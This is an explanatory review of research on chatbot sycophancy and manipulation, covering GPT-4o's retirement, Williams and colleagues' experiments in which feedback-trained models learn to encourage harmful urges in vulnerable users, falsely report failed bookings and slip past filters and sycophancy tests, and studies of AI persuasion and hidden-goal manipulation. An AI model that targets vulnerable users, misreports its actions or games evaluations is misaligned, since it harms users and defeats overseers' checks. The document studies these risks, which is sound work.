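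OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users chose it each day by then, but Fortune (2026) calculated that this could be about 100,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which ChatGPT users chose between two answers. It also quotes a man who says GPT-4o talked him out of suicide. The warmth that some users credit with saving them also appears in 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing, which a California judge had combined days before the retirement.

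In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. No court has yet tested these allegations. The reported facts fit recklessness better than intent, because OpenAI released a sycophantic chatbot despite its own experts' doubts, without having set out to build one.

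### A model trained on nothing but thumbs

ChatGPT's training combined many signals, so it can't show the effect of user approval alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated that effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further using only feedback from simulated users.

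Other language models simulated the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations, and a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote any later user messages. The Llama copy also rated the replies, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini gave more realistic ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. They repeated the process with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works with single thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, the form in which companies usually get feedback from users.

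| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The user asks for a ticket, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
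| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme, which surprised the researchers. The original model almost never behaved this way outside the advice setting, and the training method can only reinforce tactics the model happens to produce.

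The simulated recommenders described earlier generally had to look many clicks ahead before changing a user was worthwhile. But a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only has to look one reply ahead, because it influences the person who is about to rate it. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten exchanges, but the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

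In the booking setting, the chatbot exploits a gap in what users can see rather than a personal weakness, since any sensible person would thank an assistant who said the flight was booked. The therapy setting is closer to what most people mean by manipulation, because the encouragement works only on someone who already half wants it.

### The two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem would probably not give a thumbs-up to a reply that encouraged their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users rewarded harmful validation, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded sensible advice.

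When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave everybody else appropriate advice. It used descriptions of the users in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. The result was the same when the descriptions no longer said that the gameable users were gullible, so the model could use other cues.

An example with invented figures shows why training would favour a model that encourages only gameable users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and they approve of encouragement with probability 0.9 and of sensible advice with probability 0.3. For other users, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.7. A model that is always sensible gets an average approval rate of 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.692. One that always encourages gets about 0.067. One that encourages only the gameable users and is sensible with everyone else gets 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98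 × 0.7 = 0.704, the highest of the three.

The gain is tiny, and it disappears if the model misclassifies too many ordinary users. The model gains an extra 0.6 for each gameable user it identifies but loses 0.65 for each ordinary user it mistakes for a gameable one. Even if it identifies every gameable user, it gains overall only if it misclassifies fewer than about 1 in 50 ordinary users. A model that can't classify users that accurately does better by behaving sensibly with everyone.

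Williams and colleagues also trained a model with 10% gameable users and had it write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful encouragement as being for the user's own good, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. If this text reflected how the model arrived at its replies, it would be evidence of intent as Carroll and colleagues use the term, which requires only planning. Williams and colleagues are cautious because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer. They think training may have shaped the reasoning to fit whatever had been rewarded.

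### Safety training and automated filters

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and reject the harmful ones before training. The team tried four versions, including one with a list of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This is harder for a filter or a user to catch. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the worst material,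 but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. When 2% of users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared, because the test questions didn't come from the kind of user the model had learned to target. Adding safety examples improved the scores but didn't remove the behaviour. OpenAI's promised tests would presumably catch another model like HH, which flattered everybody, but a model that gave its worst replies to only a few people could pass them.

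### What simulated users leave open

No real people took part in these experiments. As with the simulated recommenders, the researchers decided which behaviour would be rewarded. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who choose the harmful action then have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly as a result.

They argue that real users need to resemble the simulated ones only occasionally, since 2% was enough. This is a good reply to the complaint that most people aren't so foolish, but it doesn't address how easily a model could recognise the vulnerable ones. One language model wrote all the background descriptions, following instructions about which traits to suggest, and real people are likely to give messier clues. Companies also combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI did, and one of those could outweigh the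 small gain from targeting vulnerable users.

Williams and colleagues didn't test on real users, partly because of the cost and partly because encouraging people to take drugs would be unethical. They point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because users reveal a good deal about themselves, while a model usually has no information about an evaluator.

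The experiments can't show whether larger models behave worse. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But the researchers reported no trend with size, and a comparison would be unfair because they tuned the training less carefully for Gemma-2. They expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

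### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared the answers of 11 leading models with those of humans, and found that the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often, including when it involved deception or breaking the law. In one of their examples, reported by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's "commendable" intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

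The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants responded to written scenarios. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

The paper's 2025 preprint gives detailed results for the live conversations, after adjusting for participants' personality, background and attitude to AI.

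| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot (rating points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.51 | 0.14 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.38 | 0.09 |
| Wish to use the chatbot again | +0.51 | 0.13 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.30 | 0.09 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.31 | 0.10 |

For comparison, each additional point on a scale of favourable attitudes to AI was associated with a rise of 0.43 in the wish to return, slightly less than the difference sycophancy made.

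People rated the flattering replies more highly even though the replies made them less ready to make peace. A company that trained on these ratings, or on whether users wanted to come back, would get more flattery. This supports the suspicion that training on return visits, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, doesn't solve the problem.

The experiments measured people's intentions soon after one conversation. They did not track whether participants later used the chatbot more or apologised less, so the evidence for the "dependence" in the title is only what people said they would do. The ratings also can't show who was right in each quarrel, and some participants may have needed to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Each effect is a difference between two chatbots, so part of it could come from the less agreeable one making people doubt themselves.

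### Who hears the criticism

Chatbots on the market already respond differently to people who seem vulnerable, though perhaps not because doing so earns approval. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used posts in which people describe conflicts and ask whether they behaved badly. They gave each post to seven models twice, once with a request to comment on "the narrator's" actions and once as a message from the user. Models that found the narrator at fault often left out that criticism when replying to the user. The share of criticisms left out ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-5 at 40.6%.

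Part of that gap may come from the wording, since only the first version asked for an evaluation. Another comparison avoids this problem. When the researchers added that the user had recently been feeling sad, lonely or distressed, most models withheld criticism of the same post more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 17 to 25 percentage points more often, depending on the emotion described. Often the models stopped giving an opinion rather than taking the user's side.

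The finding matters because a single sentence about someone's mood was enough to change what the chatbot told them about their own conduct. A friend might also hold back with someone who is distressed, and a chatbot that scolded lonely people would be worse. But Williams and colleagues' model needed this ability to adapt to the user in order to target people, and commercial models have it whether or not anyone has rewarded them for misusing it.

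### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people, from conversations that had gone badly wrong. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 labels. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

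The participants were not typical users. Some answered a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They also had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the 80% figure whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than in ordinary ones.

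Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may simply have been more affectionate. The logs can show how a chatbot took part in a delusion, but not how its training led it to do so or whether the person would have become deluded anyway.

### Customers, votes and likes

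In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over an audience instead of a single user. The models competed to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and simulated audiences chose between them. The researchers then trained the models on the winning texts. In their main results, they reported each gain alongside the other changes that came with it.

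| Contest | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest despite instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so disinformation may have nearly tripled from a low level. The audiences were also language models, which may be easier to fool than voters or customers, or may be fooled by different things.

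Even so, the experiment automates what the Polish party's social media team did by hand in the Facebook case, which was to see which posts did well and write more like them. Training led the model to write more of what succeeded with its audience. El and Zou rewarded only that success, so the deception was a by-product, as it was when Williams and colleagues rewarded approval.

### What a ranking formula can't do

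As in a feed, people reward what pleases them at the moment, and a system trained or selected on those rewards supplies more of it. Facebook's formula could also distinguish between users, but only through their records of clicks and comments, and it could only choose from existing posts. It could not detect in the middle of a conversation that a man was ashamed of wanting a drink and then write a sentence that would make him feel better about having one.

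That takes real capability, which supports those who say serious manipulation needs it, but it doesn't take much. An 8-billion-parameter model, small even in 2024, could do this in simulation after a few rounds of simple training. Nobody had to teach it the tactics, and it didn't plan beyond the next reply or two.

By Pepp and her co-authors' account, Williams and colleagues' therapy model manipulates its users, because its encouragement survived training by winning approval from people whose judgement it bypassed. GPT-4o is harder to classify because, although its flattery also won approval, most people can enjoy a compliment without being fooled by it, and many users of HH found the compliments ridiculous.

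More capable models may be able to gain approval by exploiting rarer weaknesses. If only 2 users in 1,000 were gameable in the invented example above, targeting them would raise a model's approval only if it mistook fewer than about 1 in 540 of the other users for gameable ones. A model that reads people poorly would lose approval by trying, while a better one trained on the same user feedback would gain some, though its average ratings would barely change.

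## Persuasion and manipulation tests of weaker and stronger models

A stronger chatbot may be able to exploit weaknesses that a weaker one can't detect, which would make it better at influencing people. Researchers have tested this on a large scale for political persuasion by having models of different sizes try to change people's minds. Larger models persuaded people more, but a model's later training and instructions often mattered as much as its size. The main experiments on manipulation used one model each, so they show what a capable model does with a hidden goal but not whether a weaker one would be less effective.

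### Why risk might grow with capability

A stronger system can model people better. From a few messages, it can infer that someone is lonely or short of money and guess which argument they will accept. It can also plan further ahead. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, a small network playing the trustee gave money away early to take more later, but the game had only ten rounds and five possible repayments. Winning a stranger's confidence over three months of open-ended conversation takes much more general planning.

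A language model can also write for one particular reader, which a recommender can't do. Some AI systems, known as agents, can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, such as researching a person, buying things and contacting other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that agents may pose greater risks of manipulation for this reason. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure a real person, a form of manipulation that didn't involve optimising for engagement.

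These abilities make serious manipulation possible, but a system also needs something that leads it to manipulate, such as a reward, an instruction or a habit learned from its training text. Experiments so far have mostly tested how well models write persuasive messages and use information about people. Nearly all of them end after one conversation, so they reveal little about long-term planning.

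### Persuasion ahead of planning

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes compared social media with AI-generated persuasion in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas. She thought the effects of social media were "probably overblown". She could find no clear example of an easy way to influence people on a large scale, and noted that only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She also argued that our ancestors gained from both manipulating others and resisting manipulation, so evolution shouldn't have left strangers many easy tricks to use on us.

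In her view, the supply of personal attention limits persuasion. Friends and partners probably change people's views far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can give every voter a charismatic friend. An AI companion or assistant could fill that role for millions of people at once.

Barnes thought persuasion would suit machine learning because the feedback comes quickly. She estimated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats, after which they would report their opinions. An AI might therefore learn to persuade people in conversations of minutes or hours while it was still bad at planning over months. More than three years before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, she also expected companies that trained on simple customer feedback to get systems that told people what they wanted to hear.

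She estimated the chances that developers could build three kinds of AI at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning. She gave 15% to an AI that about half of people would trust above all other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying to them. She gave 30% each to a companion with as much influence as an opinionated partner and to an assistant that people let filter their news. She called the figures "very made-up" and thought the danger was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems that seek power for themselves.

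Sam Altman made a similar forecast in an October 2023 post, which University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023), a Fox News article, reported this as a warning. Two years later, Altman described a different worry in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of something with "no intention" behind it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, said that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade".

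Barnes separates persuasion from general intelligence, as Altman did in 2023. If they are right, a system needs to be good with language to influence people deeply, but it needn't be brilliant at anything else. Such a system would be much less capable than Bostrom's superintelligence but much more capable than Facebook's formula.

### What ten times the computing power buys

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that tried to move their opinion in one direction. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

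The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the most advanced commercial models of early 2025. The researchers measured scale by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which rises with the model's size and the amount of text it learns from. They gave most of the open models the same extra training in conversation, so that these models differed mainly in scale.

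| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the compute, models tuned identically | +1.83 |
| Ten times the compute, models tuned by their developers | +0.32 (could be zero) |
| OpenAI's later tuning of GPT-4o, same scale | +3.50 |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model picks each reply, developers' models | +0.63 |
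| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
| Personal information about the user | +0.43 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a gain of about 1.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, which matches the result for identically tuned models. That is the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale alone, but the commercial chatbots that most people use didn't follow this trend.

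The largest open model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, the trend predicts a difference of about 6.8 points between them, which is large in a study where the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. Each further gain of 1.8 points would take ten times as much compute, though, so scale alone would raise persuasiveness slowly from here.

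Among the commercial models, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views the most, by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 shifted them by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by 9.1, although outside estimates put their compute at roughly five and twelve times GPT-4o's, respectively. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, built on the same scale but tuned differently, shifted them by only 8.6. The newer version may well have been more capable in ways that compute doesn't measure. Even so, a regulator who ranked these models' persuasiveness by size alone would have got the order wrong.

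Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave them a person's own explanation of their view, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and political party, but no method added more than a point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider evidence as mixed, with gains of about 3 points in some studies and little or no gain in others.

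This finding is some evidence against the premise that stronger systems gain by modelling people better. But it may hold only for opinions on policy, where the same facts seem to persuade most people. A chatbot that exploits a personal weakness needs different information, such as the fact that someone is three months sober, which their age and party wouldn't reveal.

### A small model with a large judge

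Llama 3.1 8B, an open model the same size as the one Williams and colleagues trained on user approval, shifted people's views by about 6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then had it write at least 12 drafts of every reply and used a reward model to pick the draft predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect to about 9 points, making the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Based on the trend for identically tuned models, gaining 3 points without this method would take around forty times the compute.

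The method is essentially Chai's, but it rewards belief change instead of engagement. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations in which people reported their opinions. Barnes thought $100 million would buy about five hundred times as many.

The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. However, only the model that wrote the drafts was small. The reward model that picked between them was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through a service that OpenAI sells. Chai's reward model had only 124 million parameters and still kept people talking longer, so a smaller reward model might work for persuasion too, but the researchers didn't test one.

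The reward model made commercial models only slightly more persuasive by comparison, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selecting the best one to matter much. Training the open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

### Persuasion by volume

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The researchers gave models eight strategies, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques from political psychology, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

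Many of those claims were false. Across the whole study 81% were accurate, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. Its newer tuning had made it more persuasive than the August 2024 version but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Using a reward model on the open models lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

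When the researchers told the largest open model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better, so lying doesn't seem to be what made the models persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. Among models the researchers had tuned identically, the larger, more capable ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

Giving someone true and relevant facts is among the most respectable ways to persuade them, and these results differ from the feared case of machines that play on people's insecurities. But the reward model scored replies only on how much they were likely to change a belief, not on whether they were true. On Klenk's account, that indifference to truth is close to what makes influence manipulative, even though most of what the model told people was correct.

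### Debaters and canvassers

Many people guess that persuasion has a ceiling and that skilled people are already near it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the second part of that guess in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The study involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers added a follow-up survey after the paper first appeared in June 2026.

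The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
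|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

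AI also did better than human canvassers when money was at stake. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The lead depended on speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

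Being as persuasive per word as a champion debater takes considerable ability, which a weak language model presumably lacks. But the advantage beyond human skill came from typing speed and volume, which language models have had for years. Altman's forecast has come true for short text conversations, though in a less strange form than "superhuman" suggests.

### How high the ceiling might be

A conversation can evidently persuade people more than the best human persuaders do, though there may be a limit somewhat above their level. In the 2026 experiments, roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If that pattern held, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in one conversation. The AI was already sending around 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.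 Reading speed would therefore limit a system that persuades by volume fairly soon. A different method, such as building trust over weeks, wouldn't face this limit, but nobody has tested one at this scale.

The effects also fade with time. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the 2025 study, by contrast, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

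Barnes had listed this among her reasons for doubt, since what people report just after a conversation isn't necessarily what they will believe or act on later. But a lasting shift of nearly 2 points from a single quarter-hour chat is not trivial, and many people talk to chatbots every day. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up is an open question, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work.

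False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to. This matters more for manipulation than any of the averages. If readers can't catch falsehoods, a company or campaign that trained a model purely to persuade would get no complaints from its audience to warn it that the model was making false claims.

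### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied influence that is closer to most definitions of manipulation. They asked 233 people to work through invented problems with the help of GPT-4o. Some chose between products such as fitness trackers, and others between ways to handle an emotional difficulty such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful option might be, for example, a product that did not exist or one that came with an expensive subscription.

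The researchers gave GPT-4o one of three sets of instructions. The neutral set told it to help the person. Under the manipulative set, it secretly earned points for steering the person to a particular harmful option. The third set kept this secret incentive and added a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency. People rated the options before and after talking with the chatbot for at least ten turns.

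| Version of GPT-4o | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden goal, but the gap is large either way. Adding the list of tactics did not increase the share of people who switched. In the financial problems, it moved people's ratings somewhat further, but more people also mentioned signs that the chatbot had an ulterior motive (29%, compared with 13% for the hidden goal alone).

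Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation doesn't require sophisticated tactics or expertise. That is true of the person who sets up the chatbot, who can simply state a goal, but less clearly true of the chatbot itself. Even without the list, GPT-4o had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses, along with the results of a personality test. It had presumably also learned about guilt trips and false urgency in training. The list may have added nothing because GPT-4o had already learned what was on it. If so, the experiment shows how much of the necessary skill a capable model already has.

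The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. Many people also moved to bad options with the neutral version, when nobody was trying to lead them there.

### Trying and succeeding

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, which makes it wrong even when it fails. They measure how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how often people change.

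In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal of shifting their views in one direction. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it just the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards people could act on their views, for instance by giving up part of their payment for a cause. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious.

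Another language model measured attempts at manipulation by checking every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

The number of attempts more than tripled, but success didn't rise in proportion. On policy, both versions changed people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In finance, the instruction to manipulate helped strengthen views people already leaned towards, but it didn't win over more opponents or get people to stake more money. In the health experiments, the instruction did win over more opponents, while the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

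Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs, while disparaging some group and casting doubt on people's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because a model may appeal to fear or guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. The success measure also includes every change of mind, even those from honest argument, so it can't show how often manipulation worked.

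Together with the trial by Sabour and colleagues, this suggests that the hidden goal accounts for most of the effect and that recognisable tactics add little. A model that argued selectively for the wrong supplement, in a friendly tone and without appealing to fear, could still mislead people, even though a count of tactics would not flag it.

Neither experiment compared a weak model with a strong one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, report that recent models trained to reason step by step persuade much better than earlier generations. But they tested how well the models persuaded other language models, which may give way to arguments that a person would ignore. The missing experiment would give each of the identically tuned models from the 2025 persuasion study the same hidden goal and measure whether people's harmful choices rise with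 model scale, as their changes of opinion did.

### Manipulation as a threshold

Some AI companies have policies that name dangerous capabilities and set a level for each at which stronger safeguards apply. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point of severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues built on the tests the company reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

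OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. The company said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse. Those two measures restrict what customers do, so they wouldn't have caught the sycophantic update that OpenAI released later in April, which resulted from the company's own training.

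One objection to thresholds is that they measure what a model can do to one person, and so miss weak systems with wide reach. Facebook's 2018 formula couldn't write text, so no test of this kind would have flagged it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see something online varies far more than its power to persuade each of them, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people agree to argue with a very persuasive chatbot and each shifts by a lasting 1.9 points. A feed that shifts 50 million people by only 0.05 points each would produce about 13 times as much total change.

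A defender of thresholds can answer that total change is the wrong measure. A shift of 0.05 points in everybody may alter no one's behaviour, while a system that persuades one official to hand over a password could do enormous damage. Companies wrote these policies to catch severe harms that new models make possible, and they need something they can test before release. Reach depends on who deploys the model and to how many people, not on the model itself, so rules about products suit it better than tests of capability.

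That answer is sound, but it relies on someone else to monitor weak systems. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques applies however capable a system is, though only if the technique causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A company's framework covers its own most advanced models, so it wouldn't cover a recommender, or a free 8-billion-parameter model that an outsider has paired with a reward model.

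Counting attempts, as Akbulut and colleagues did, would work as well on a weak chatbot as on a strong one. A company could then multiply the rate by the number of replies its product sends. At Gemini's rate of 8.8% with only a hidden goal, a product that sent 10 million replies a day would make at least one attempt in 880,000 of them.
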